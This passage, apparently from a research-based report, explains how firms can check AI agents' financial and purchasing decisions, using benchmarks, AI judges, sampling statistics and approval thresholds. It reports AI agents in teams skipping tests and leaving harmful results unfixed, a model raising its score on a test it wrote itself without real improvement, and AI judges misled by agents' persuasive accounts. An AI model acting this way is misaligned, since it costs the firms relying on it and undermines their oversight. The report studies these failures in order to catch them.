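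The formula that caught the error came from the company, and the answer being checked had no influence on it. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) had already built a checker, *VeriFin*, on this principle. It takes the formula from the question, the company's filing or a list of standard definitions, and abstains if none of these settles which formula to use. In one test on filed company data, VeriFin accepted none of 92 wrong answers, while four other methods accepted between 6 and 92. This result is very good but not a guarantee, because a checker that accepts 3% of wrong answers would still accept none of 92 about 6% of the time.

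FinVerify's extraction step is its weak point. The quote test stops the model from inventing evidence, but the model can still attach the wrong year or unit to a real figure. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### How well it works, and on what

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with two other methods. One was an AI judge, a model asked to accept or reject each answer. The other accepted every answer that contained a usable claim. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Decision accuracy is the share of accept and reject verdicts that are right, leaving out abstentions. Coverage is the share of cases that get a verdict.

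| Dataset | FinVerify's evidence | Precision: FinVerify | Precision: AI judge | Precision: no check | Decision accuracy: FinVerify | Decision accuracy: AI judge | FinVerify's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs (357) | Record of the run, tables from annual reports | 76.7% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 70.3% | 62.9% | 81.2% |
| XBRLFiling (600) | Filed company data and formulas | 99.8% | 98.4% | 83.9% | 97.0% | 58.0% | 99.3% |
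| FinanceBench (67) | Passages and the company's filing | 87.9% | 69.7% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 52.2% | 74.6% |
| FinQA (600) | A short text and table | 89.0% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 37.7% | 86.2% |
| TAT-QA (600) | A short text and table | 92.1% | 93.1% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 40.7% | 93.5% |

FinVerify does best where it has an independent source for the right answer. XBRLFiling asks for totals such as current assets, and for 591 of its 600 questions the company has filed both the components and the formula. FinVerify rejected 94 wrong answers there and accepted one. On TAT-QA, it had only the text and table that the answering model had already seen, and it rejected 4 of 59 wrong answers. Its precision on TAT-QA was barely higher than a firm would get by accepting every answer.

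On XBRLFiling, FinVerify's decisions were 97.0% accurate and the AI judge's were 58.0%. The judge scored badly because it rejected 247 of the 501 right answers; it accepted only four wrong ones. The gap partly reflects access to evidence, since FinVerify could consult the whole filing while the judge saw only an excerpt with the requested total removed. Both also relied on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, so the result is a poor guide to how a stronger judge with the same documents would do.

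The agent runs are closest to real work, and FinVerify found them hardest. They contain long answers with several parts, some of them matters of interpretation. Here is what happened to all 357:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (167) | 69 | 65 | 33 |
| Wrong answers (190) | 21 | 135 | 34 |

Precision of 76.7% means that 21 of the 90 accepted answers were wrong, or nearly one in four. Without the check, more than half would have been wrong, but the error rate is still too high for any firm to make payments based on the accepted answers. FinVerify also saved little reading, because it accepted only a quarter of the answers and somebody would still have to look at the other 267. A third of the rejected answers were right, and the abstentions were split almost evenly between right and wrong. The coverage figure of 81.2% includes rejections as well as acceptances,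 so it does not mean that four-fifths of the answers were ready to use.

Precision also depends on how often the agent is wrong. FinVerify accepted 41% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for a better agent that got only 5% of its answers wrong, then out of 1,000 answers, FinVerify would accept about 393 of the 950 right ones and 5 or 6 of the 50 wrong ones. About 1.4% of the accepted answers would be wrong. But the rates might not hold, because a better agent's remaining errors may be harder to detect.

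FinVerify would also probably do worse elsewhere than it did on the agent runs, because Guan and colleagues derived their categories from the same 190 errors they used in that test. They did not measure how much each check contributed, and they recommend the system as an aid to human reviewers.

### Right number, wrong account

An agent can copy a figure exactly from an official document and still give the wrong answer. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents how many shares in the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The agent built on GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is in the filing but is the holding of only one firm within the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

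NumTrace judges each number on two separate tests. The first checks whether the digits and arithmetic match the source, and the second checks whether the number belongs to the company, concept, period, unit and scope that the agent claimed for it. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed the first test about 99% of the time and the second about 94% of the time. On questions about groups of investment managers, about 91% of claims from the three agents tested passed the first test, but fewer than half passed the second.

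Depending on the agent, 68% to 82% of the claims that failed any test used a correct number in the wrong context. One agent reported Microsoft's first-quarter debt figure as the year-end figure. Another read a column of dollars as thousands of dollars, turning $542 into $0.54 million. The share is high partly because the scoring also counts correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, but even excluding those cases, such errors were still the largest group.

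The wholesaler's equivalent mistake is matching an invoice to the delivery record of a different order. The quantities may still agree, especially if the wholesaler often buys in hundreds. In one part of the FinBalance tests, 52% of the ledger entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong supporting documents. A check on amounts alone would have passed these entries. The wholesaler's code should match on order number, supplier and product as well as quantity.

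Checking programs can also have bugs. When Zhu and colleagues corrected 18 kinds of fault in their scoring program, the share of Claude's claims that passed the second test rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the claims had not changed. Of the 216 rules behind their reference answers, only 22 came from an outside authority such as the US securities regulator. The researchers chose the other 194 themselves, and another careful team might have made some of those choices differently.

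### When the records or the rule are wrong

A match is only as reliable as the documents it compares. If a warehouse clerk types 100 without counting, the three documents agree and the wholesaler overpays by €480. The same thing happens, less visibly, if the software fills in the delivery record from the supplier's shipping notice, because the match then compares the supplier's figure with itself. Somebody has to count the boxes, preferably without knowing how many the invoice lists.

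Sometimes the documents contradict one another, and the right response is to report the conflict. Tumpati and colleagues included 230 sets of contradictory documents. In a separate experiment, they showed models where the balance sheets they had reported disagreed with their own entries, and let them revise once. The balance sheets improved by 30 to 33 percentage points, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions. A firm that sends every failed check back to the agent may therefore get figures that agree without learning of the underlying problem. It would be safer to log the first failure before the agent tries to fix it.

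Rules also go out of date. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) built a test set of 60 agent failures, 24 of which came from outdated procedures or reference material. They chose that mix, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. If the wholesaler's new contract lowers the price from €48 to €45 but nobody updates the price list, the agent orders at €48, the supplier bills €48, and the match passes even though the price is wrong.

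### Finding out what the rule is

Often nobody has written the rule down, or several people each know only part of it. *AppSci-Bench*, by Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), includes a task designed around this problem. AI models had to build an agent that reviews supplier invoices and flags those that a person should examine. They could look at some of the company's data and interview a simulated employee, also an AI model, who gave details only when asked. The sample data left out every example of several kinds of fault, so a model had to ask the employee to learn the whole rule.

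The researchers then ran each finished agent on 60 new invoices. Code checked whether the agent flagged the right invoices and named the right fault, which made up 80% of the score. An AI judge's rating of the agent's reasons made up the other 20%.

Two people attempted the same job with an AI coding assistant. Both scored 0.99 out of 1 and got 92% of the requirements from the simulated employee, one in 26 turns of conversation and the other in 5. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72 over three attempts, and its scores varied widely. Claude Opus 5 was even less consistent, scoring 97% in one set-up and 26% in another on a strict measure that takes the worst of three builds for each invoice.

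Two of the three agents Opus 5 built in that set-up returned their answers in the wrong format, so the 26% does not mean that it misunderstood the invoices. Across this and two similar tasks, 19 of 25 format failures happened because the model had not found out from the employee which fields the answer needed. This is a more basic omission than missing a subtle point of policy, and a firm would notice it immediately. A firm would find it much harder to spot an agent that returned correctly formatted answers based on an incomplete rule.

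The models' own tests were a poor guide to performance on new invoices. In the one recorded attempt by Opus 4.8 to improve an invoice agent against a test it had written itself, the agent's score rose by 55 points on that test but did not change on the new invoices. A wholesaler that has an AI model build its invoice checker should keep back some invoices with known answers and test the checker on those.

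Invoices are well suited to this kind of checking once the rule is known. Srivastava and colleagues used an AI model to check whether each reference answer followed from the written policy. According to the model, it did for 59 of the 60 invoices, but for only 28 of 50 contracts in a compliance task, where the policy's definitions were narrower than those used by the people who labelled the contracts. Some of the model's results may be wrong, but the difference is large. Two careful people applying the same policy would probably agree on nearly every invoice but disagree on quite a few contracts.

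### Orders that match but should not exist

Suppose the wholesaler sells 10 units of a product a week and has 400 in stock. Its agent orders another 100 at €48 each. The supplier delivers all 100 and bills €4,800, and the agent pays. The wholesaler now has enough stock for 50 weeks, but the three-way match passes, and so would a test of each of the five audit assertions, because the purchase happened and the books record it correctly.

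The match could not have caught this, because the order is the standard it checks against. When a human buyer places the order and an agent pays the bill, the order is independent evidence of what the firm wanted. When one agent does both, the match still checks the supplier but not the agent's decision to buy.

In a case as plain as this one, the wholesaler could add a rule that uses its sales records to block any order taking stock above 12 weeks of sales. But the rule would also block a sensible purchase before a big promotion, and it would allow an order for 100 units of an out-of-stock product that customers are about to stop buying. Whether either order is worth placing depends on future demand, which is not in any record.

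## How can a decision be checked when there is no reference answer?

No record can settle whether the wholesaler should have ordered another 100 units. The same problem arises when an agent sets a price, approves a loan, shortlists job applicants or chooses between two suppliers. Code can check the facts and arithmetic behind such a decision, but the rest of the decision is a matter of judgment.

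A firm can have experts review the agent's decisions, ask a second AI model to judge them, run the agent several times on the same case, test it on past cases, or run it alongside staff without letting it act. Each method misses some errors, so firms usually need several. For *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 specialists about agents in drug development, where reference answers are often missing too. The specialists wanted a mix of human review, comparison with past cases and continued monitoring, and didn't trust any single score. *VITAL* proposes a framework based on the interviews and existing standards, so it supports combining methods but can't show which one catches the most errors.

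### Expert review against written criteria

The firm can write down what a good decision requires and have people who know the work mark a sample of the agent's decisions against those criteria. For choosing a supplier, the criteria might be that the agent compared at least three offers, used current prices, allowed for the cost of late deliveries and gave reasons that the records support. Reviewers should see the information the agent had but not the outcome, to avoid the outcome bias described earlier.

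Experts can find bad reasoning behind a plausible answer if they can read the record of the agent's run. Burugupalli and colleagues give the example of an agent that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial. It reads the trial's requirements correctly and finds the right enrolment history, but one step fails to pass on the hospitals' current capacity, so the ranking is misleading even though it looks fine. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if it ranked suppliers on price and reliability after losing the information that one of them closes in August.

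Reviewers will miss whatever the criteria leave out, and they often disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used collections of essays and chatbot conversations that people had rated on graded scales. In the six with several raters per item, a rater gave the same mark as the rounded average of the others only 51% to 73% of the time. Experts may agree more often on loan files than on essays, and a firm can find out by having two experts mark some of the same cases separately. If they often disagree, an agent that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

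### Repeated runs

AI models can give different answers to the same question. If an agent is given the same records three times and recommends ordering 100 units, then 20, then 60, the firm can tell that the recommendation is unreliable even if it doesn't know the right quantity.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same case doesn't expose an error that it makes every time. Suppose two agents are each wrong in 10% of runs. One makes its errors at random, so the majority answer from five runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. The other always fails on the same tenth of cases, perhaps because it misunderstands seasonal demand. Its majority answer is still wrong 10% of the time.

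The firm can also test the decision by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the suppliers or the name on a job application. If the decision changes, the agent was relying on something irrelevant.

### A second AI model as judge

An AI judge receives the decision, the evidence and the criteria, and returns a verdict with reasons. It costs so little that a firm can have it review every decision instead of a sample. Whether that helps depends on how many errors it catches and how many sound decisions it wrongly flags.

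Researchers can measure both by planting errors in documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 marked errors. The errors range from impossible dates, such as 30 February, to a growth rate in the text that contradicts the table below it. GPT-4o generated the errors and human experts vetted them. A reviewing model got credit only if it correctly identified both the faulty sentence and the type of error.

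In the table, precision is the share of a model's flags that were right, and recall is the share of errors the model found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 67.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.8% | 37.5% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 33.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 25.3% | 29.4% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 15.2% | 23.3% |
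| GPT-4o-mini | 21.9% | 16.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 16.0% | 19.1% | 17.4% |
| Dianjin-R1-7B (finance model) | 27.3% | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| Fin-R1 (finance model) | – | – | 3.2% |
| Two finance students, 100 documents | – | – | 63.6% |

The documents contain 4.2 errors on average. At these rates, GPT-4o would find nearly three of them and raise nearly five false alarms per document. The students' flags were correct much more often, more than 80% of the time in each of the three broad categories of error, but the students found only 44% to 61% of the errors. GPT-4o did worst on errors that required reasoning across the document, where its F1 score fell to 38%.

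He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025. GPT-5 later reached an F1 of 53.4% on a small English set, and current models probably do better still. The strict scoring also makes the results look worse than they would in an office, where finding the faulty sentence would be useful even with the wrong label. But planted errors may be easier to find than ones that somebody has tried to explain away. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real company filings that led to enforcement by the US securities regulator, and even strong models had limited success connecting the figures with management's explanations and known types of fraud.

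*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from an AI judge on financial spreadsheets built by agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the spreadsheets as pass or fail on criteria such as correct calculations and readable formulas, and agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 markings. Its balanced accuracy, which weights passes and failures equally even if one is more common, was 88%, and its F1 was 0.85. In a separate test with planted errors, it caught 50 of 54.

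The judge caught an error that a comparison of final answers would have missed. One agent had added up the wrong four quarters, but the figures were so similar that the final answer was still right. The judge found the faulty range. Its four misses included both planted errors in absolute references, which keep a formula pointing at the same cell when someone copies it.

Yen and colleagues gave the MBABench judge a reference solution along with the criteria, though, and a firm judging a loan or a price has no such solution. Five finance experts also spent more than 700 hours refining the criteria, planting the errors and marking the agents' work. The 92% is therefore probably too optimistic for decisions that have neither good criteria nor a worked answer.

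Poor criteria can make a judge almost useless. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested 14 AI models on 43 consistent sets of company accounts and 62 sets with one planted error. Nine models wrongly flagged at least 95% of the consistent sets. This was probably due in large part to the instructions, which told the models to check whether the parts of a total added up, even though the accounts often showed only some of the parts. One model flagged none of the consistent sets. It caught every planted error when the false figures had odd decimals, and 79% when Panda rounded them like the other figures.

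Fixed code had a similar trade-off. Using 15 rules raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors in Panda's full collection, while using 30 caught every error but also flagged every consistent set. The AI judge that Guan and colleagues compared with FinVerify also rejected many right answers. A firm should therefore test a judge on good decisions as well as bad ones before relying on it.

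A judge should get the underlying records, since an agent's own account of a bad purchase may be persuasive. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), AI models audited the records of simulated trading agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.3% and GPT-5.5 averaged 85.0%. The models were often good at spotting mechanical facts, such as when a risk limit had changed an order, but misleading wording could cause them to make mistakes.

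### Why two judges are worth less than two checks

Suppose a judge misses 10% of bad decisions. If a second judge also misses 10% and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad decisions (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both.

But the two judges may have learned from similar data and may make mistakes on the same cases. If the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the share that both miss is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9. With ρ = 0.56, this is about 6%, so 60 bad decisions get through instead of 10. The second judge then catches only 40 of the 100 bad decisions that the first misses, instead of 90.

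*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two AI responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. The paper calculates the effective number of independent judges as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which for these three is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Ten smaller open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

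The formula measures how much independent evidence a group of judges provides and doesn't predict how accurate its majority vote will be. Adding weaker models to the three frontier judges gave more independent evidence, because the weaker and frontier models made different mistakes, but the mixed group was slightly less accurate than the frontier group (91.5% against 93.3%).

A second judge from another company may still make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, which suggests that switching developers helps. But it also found that accurate models tended to make similar errors. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs from the same company.

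Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem when they tried to send difficult cases to a second judge. Other AI judges repeated 96% of the most confident mistakes made by Jev, a fast, cheap judging model, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Mistakes were identified by comparison with human ratings, some of which may have been wrong, but the judges clearly provided little independent evidence.

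Agreement between models can also mislead a firm that is deciding which rules need a judge. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had four AI models sort the parts of financial and legal rules into those that fixed code could settle and those that required judgment. Selecting cases more strictly raised agreement with a reference model from 30% to 77%, but it did not change the share that code could actually settle, because the reference model was prone to the same mistakes as the models doing the sorting.

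A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. For a large stock order, code could compare the quantity with past sales while an experienced buyer reviews the forecast. Both checks may be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

### Agents that check less in teams

Some firms divide work among several agents, for example one that forecasts demand, one that picks a supplier and one that places the order. Each agent may do its own part and leave the overall result to the others, so this setup may not provide the extra checks it seems to.

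*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. Within each comparison, all the agents used the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the single agent's software caught 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

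The teams tested the finished software less often, found fewer of its harmful results, and were less likely to fix those they found. Across the models, single agents' software caught about 24 points more cases than the teams'. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They call this diffusion of responsibility. An AI model identified these behaviours by reading the transcripts, so the figures depend partly on its judgment.

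Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether the agents reviewed one another, worked with dedicated reviewers or sent everything to the manager. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Together, these two changes raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points on average. The responsible agent alone added 26 points, and the written requirements alone added 15.

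The same combination was also the most reliable in a task about recommending news articles, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. All the models were Claude models, and the tasks measured how teams traded safety against cost, not whether they made correct business decisions. Still, a wholesaler could try the same remedy at little cost by having one agent check each order from forecast to delivery against written requirements, with the power to change or stop it.

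### Testing on past cases and alongside staff

Backtesting means giving the agent past cases with only the information available at the time, then comparing its decisions with what staff decided and what happened. The wholesaler could run two years of purchasing decisions through its agent in an afternoon and see whether the agent orders too much before quiet months or favours one supplier without good reason.

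Staff make mistakes, so an agent that disagrees with their past decisions isn't necessarily wrong. Past records also show only the results of the decisions they made. If a buyer chose supplier A and the agent prefers supplier B, the records don't show whether B would have delivered on time.

Information from the future can also leak into the test. Somebody may have corrected a sales forecast afterward, or the AI model may have learned from its training data which companies later failed. A study by He and colleagues reduced a similar risk by using documents published after the models' training data ended. A firm can likewise test on recent cases, though it will have fewer of them, and many will not have a known outcome yet.

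In parallel running, the agent receives live cases and records what it would do, while staff make the real decisions without seeing its answers. Because the cases are live, the agent cannot use information from after the decision. Parallel running also reveals practical problems, such as missing documents and late stock counts, that may not appear in tidy old records.

Suppose the agent and the buyer disagree on 40 of 500 orders. An expert can compare the two decisions on each of the 40 without knowing which was the agent's. The expert should also check some of the other 460, because the agent and the buyer may have relied on the same bad forecast.

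Parallel running can't show how customers, suppliers and competitors would react to the agent, because they never see its prices or offers. A pricing agent that looks sensible for a month might start a price war once its prices take effect. A firm can only find this out by letting the agent make real decisions, perhaps for a few products at first and within tight limits.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

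A lender may wait months to find out whether a borrower will repay, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have. Suppose an agent rejects 400 of 1,000 applicants, and 100 of the 400 would have repaid. The lender's loan records don't show that it lost those 100 good customers. If the agent becomes stricter and approves only the 200 safest applicants, the default rate falls and the agent appears to have improved, even though it now rejects many more people who would have repaid.

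The bias also affects tests of a new agent. Outcomes are known only for applicants the old system approved, who are safer than average. A new agent may look accurate on them but do badly on the full range of applicants.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on this problem, because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including to people it would normally have rejected. In this group, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

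Selection can't fully explain that difference. Monedo rejected 18,047 other applicants, and even if all of them had failed to repay, the overall rate would have been only about 58%. The random group must have differed in some other way, perhaps because they applied at a different time. The simulation in the same paper gives a clearer comparison because the researchers knew every applicant's outcome. The bad rate among loans approved by a scoring model appeared to be 1.4% when the model was tested on accepted applicants, but was about 21% when it was tested on a representative group of applicants.

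A lender can get direct evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, but it will lose money on many of those loans. Kozodoi and colleagues offer a cheaper method, which estimates each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, uses those estimates to fill in the missing outcomes many times, and averages the results. They tested it on Monedo's data by estimating how well a model ranked borrowers, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method reduced the typical error in that estimate from 0.123 to 0.011. It still depends on reasonable starting estimates for people the lender has never observed.

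An employer doesn't see how rejected candidates would have performed, and a wholesaler doesn't see how suppliers it didn't choose would have performed. Similarly, a retailer sees how much it sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at another. The retailer can try different prices in similar shops, but an employer can't easily hire people at random, so it has to rely more on expert review.

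### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a firm can reliably judge each decision it samples. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the firm needs enough error-free cases to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3 ÷ p cases when p is small.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean random cases needed |
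|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

From the 300 clean invoices in the earlier example, the firm can therefore rule out an error rate of 1%, but it has little evidence about whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If it finds one error in the 300, it can only conclude that the rate is below about 1.6%.

Reviewers who miss errors weaken the evidence further. If a reviewer catches only two-thirds of errors, 300 cases with no detected errors support an error rate below about 1.5%, rather than 1%. Review also takes time. If an expert needs 15 minutes per case, 30,000 cases would take 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one person's work.

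Random sampling also wastes effort when a few decisions carry most of the risk. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 20,000 purchasing decisions a year, 20 of them for more than €50,000. A random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of missing all 20. The wholesaler should review all of the large orders and a random sample of the rest. It could also add to the review orders for new products or from new suppliers, and invented cases designed to be difficult.

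It then has to keep the results separate. If it finds 2 errors in the 20 large orders and 3 in a random 300 of the others, the error rates are 10% and 1%. Dividing all 5 errors by all 320 cases gives 1.6%, which is too high for the agent's work as a whole (about 1%) and far too low for the large orders, which matter most.

### When the model changes

All these results apply to only one version of the agent. A new model may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. Srinivasan and colleagues found that Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, had the largest gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task and the smallest in the news task. Neither an older model's results nor Mythos Preview's results on the other task would have reliably predicted these gaps.

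Changes to the instructions, tools, data or AI judge can have similar effects. If the judge becomes stricter, the agent's score will fall even though its decisions are the same. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore want firms to decide in advance which changes require revalidation.

A firm can keep a few hundred cases that experts have already reviewed and run each new version of its agent on them before it goes live. Most of the answers will probably match the previous version's, so experts can concentrate on those that changed. The firm should replace some of the cases regularly, because developers who keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same test may not improve it much on other cases.

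This catches large changes for the worse but can't show that rare errors are still rare. At 1,000 decisions a month, the wholesaler would need 30 months to collect 30,000 cases, and the agent would probably be running on a different model long before then. Lenders also have to wait to see whether a loan goes bad, and by then they may have replaced the model that approved it.

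## When should an agent's decision go to a person for approval?

When a firm can't be sure that its agent's decisions are right, it can have a person approve some of them before they take effect. Escalation means passing a decision to a person instead of carrying it out, and an approval threshold is the amount, risk or level of uncertainty above which the agent must escalate. If the wholesaler sets its threshold too low, the clerk spends the day approving correct payments, but if it sets the threshold too high, expensive mistakes go through. The law requires human oversight of some decisions, but for most purchases and payments the firm can choose when to require approval.

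### The cost rule

Suppose a decision is right with probability p, a mistake costs L and a review costs c. If the agent goes ahead alone, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If a perfect reviewer checks the decision first, the firm pays c and no mistake gets through. Review is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × L is more than c, or

p < 1 − c ÷ L.

If a review costs €8 and a mistake costs €800, the agent should escalate unless it is at least 99% likely to be right (1 − 8 ÷ 800 = 0.99). *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are accurate.

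Reviewers don't catch every mistake. If a reviewer catches a share k, the review saves (1 − p) × k × L on average and is worthwhile only when that is more than c. With k at 50%, the threshold in the example falls from 99% to 98%, because the same €8 review prevents half as much loss on average.

This version assumes that the reviewer never turns a correct decision into a wrong one. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, instead treat the reviewer as someone who makes the decision afresh and is sometimes wrong. Review then improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. They tested this on a model that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. The break-even reviewer accuracy was about 93% according to the formula and between 90% and 95% in simulations. By the same logic, if the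 wholesaler's agent gets 99% of invoices right, a clerk who reworks each one from scratch and gets 2% wrong will introduce more errors than they correct. The clerk should change a payment only after finding evidence of a mistake.

The threshold also depends on what the agent proposes to do. In the river example, Yu and colleagues assume that missing a dangerous day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. The model should escalate a "safe" prediction if there is more than a 1% chance that it is wrong, but a "dangerous" one only if that chance is above 33%. For the wholesaler's agent, if a wrong payment loses €800 and a wrongly held invoice costs a €20 late fee, paying without approval requires 99% confidence, but holding requires only 60%.

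### Turning the rule into a money limit

Most firms would rather give an agent a limit in euros than a probability. To get one, the wholesaler needs four numbers: the cost of a review (c), the error rate (q), the share of errors the reviewer catches (k), and the share of a wrong payment that it never gets back (u). Reviewing a payment of amount A saves q × k × u × A on average, so review pays when

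A > c ÷ (q × k × u).

Suppose a review costs €8, 1% of payments are wrong and the wholesaler fails to recover 40% of the money in a wrong payment. With a perfect reviewer, the approval limit is 8 ÷ (0.01 × 0.4) = €2,000. If the reviewer catches half the errors, the limit rises to €4,000. The €5,000 limit from the start of the story would be right for a clerk who catches 40% of the errors.

| Error rate | Share never recovered | Share of errors caught | Limit |
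|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 100% | €2,000 |
| 1% | 40% | 50% | €4,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | €1,600 |
| 1% | 4% | 50% | €40,000 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 50% | €40,000 |

A worse reviewer leads to a higher limit because each review prevents less loss. Payments between €2,000 and €4,000 are no safer when the clerk is careless, but having that clerk check them costs more than it saves. Larger payments stay risky even after review. On a €10,000 payment, the wholesaler spends €8 on the clerk and still expects to lose 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 × €10,000 = €20. If that is too much, the wholesaler needs a better check. A lower limit won't help, because payments of this size are already reviewed.

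The share lost depends on how much of each payment is wrong. The 40% figure assumes the whole payment was wrong, as when an agent pays an invoice that was never due. In the short delivery, only €480 of the €4,800 was wrong. If all errors were like that and the wholesaler failed to recover 40% of each overpayment, it would lose 4% of the invoice, and the limit would be €40,000. A firm should work out this share from its own records of past mistakes.

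The error rate depends heavily on the model. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers. In 27 tasks that mainly tested calculation and accounting, Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes and GPT-6 Luna failed 13. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Chen and colleagues recommend basing an agent's spending authority on its measured performance. They work for BlockRun, whose gateway connected the agents to their models, and they scored only one attempt per agent at each task. The benchmark can help rule out weak models, but it can't supply the error rate for the formula, because a model that makes no mistakes in 27 tasks could still have an error rate of about 10%.

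The cost of a review includes the clerk's wages and, according to *Queue & AI* (2026), the cost of making other work wait for the same reviewer. If each review causes €4 of delay elsewhere, its cost rises from €8 to €12, and the limit for a clerk who catches half the errors rises from €4,000 to €6,000. Reviewers may also become less reliable as escalations pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the best limit then depends on how many cases it sends them. Suppose the wholesaler lowers its limit and the extra reviews cause the clerk to catch a quarter of errors instead of half. The right limit then becomes €8,000, so the wholesaler has moved its limit in the wrong direction. Yu and colleagues show that a clerk with time for only 20 reviews a day should take the 20 with the largest expected saving, which may include a doubtful €3,000 payment ahead of a routine €6,000 one.

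### Irreversible, small and linked payments

How easily the firm can undo a payment matters as much as its size. The wholesaler can deduct an overpayment to a monthly supplier from the next bill, but it may never recover money sent to a stranger in cryptocurrency. As the table shows, the limit with a half-reliable reviewer is €1,600 when nothing is recoverable and €40,000 when the wholesaler loses only 4%. A €5,000 limit can therefore be too strict for one payee and too loose for another.

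Small payments are rarely worth reviewing one at a time. If an agent makes 1,000 payments of €100, 1% of them are wrong, and 40% of the money paid in error can't be recovered, the expected loss is €400. Reviewing them all would cost €8,000. But a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. A supplier that bills a €12,000 order in four parts of €3,000 stays under a €4,000 limit each time, which can happen without any dishonesty. The wholesaler can add a second limit on the total the agent pays each supplier in a month.

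Errors that share a cause are a bigger problem. If misreading a contract would affect 20 invoices from the same supplier, reviewing the first one protects all 20 payments, and the limit for that invoice drops from €4,000 to €200. The wholesaler should therefore review the first invoice under each new contract, even if it is fairly small, and then return to the normal limit. It should do the same for the first payments after changing the agent's model or instructions.

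Errors that share a cause also concentrate losses. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments of €100, the wholesaler will lose about €400 if errors are independent. If there is instead a 1% chance that all the payments are wrong together, the expected loss is still €400, but the possible loss is €40,000. The cost rule treats these two cases as equal because it uses only averages, but a small firm should treat them differently. The simplest protection is a cap on how much the agent can spend before somebody checks its work.

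### Can the agent's confidence supply the probability?

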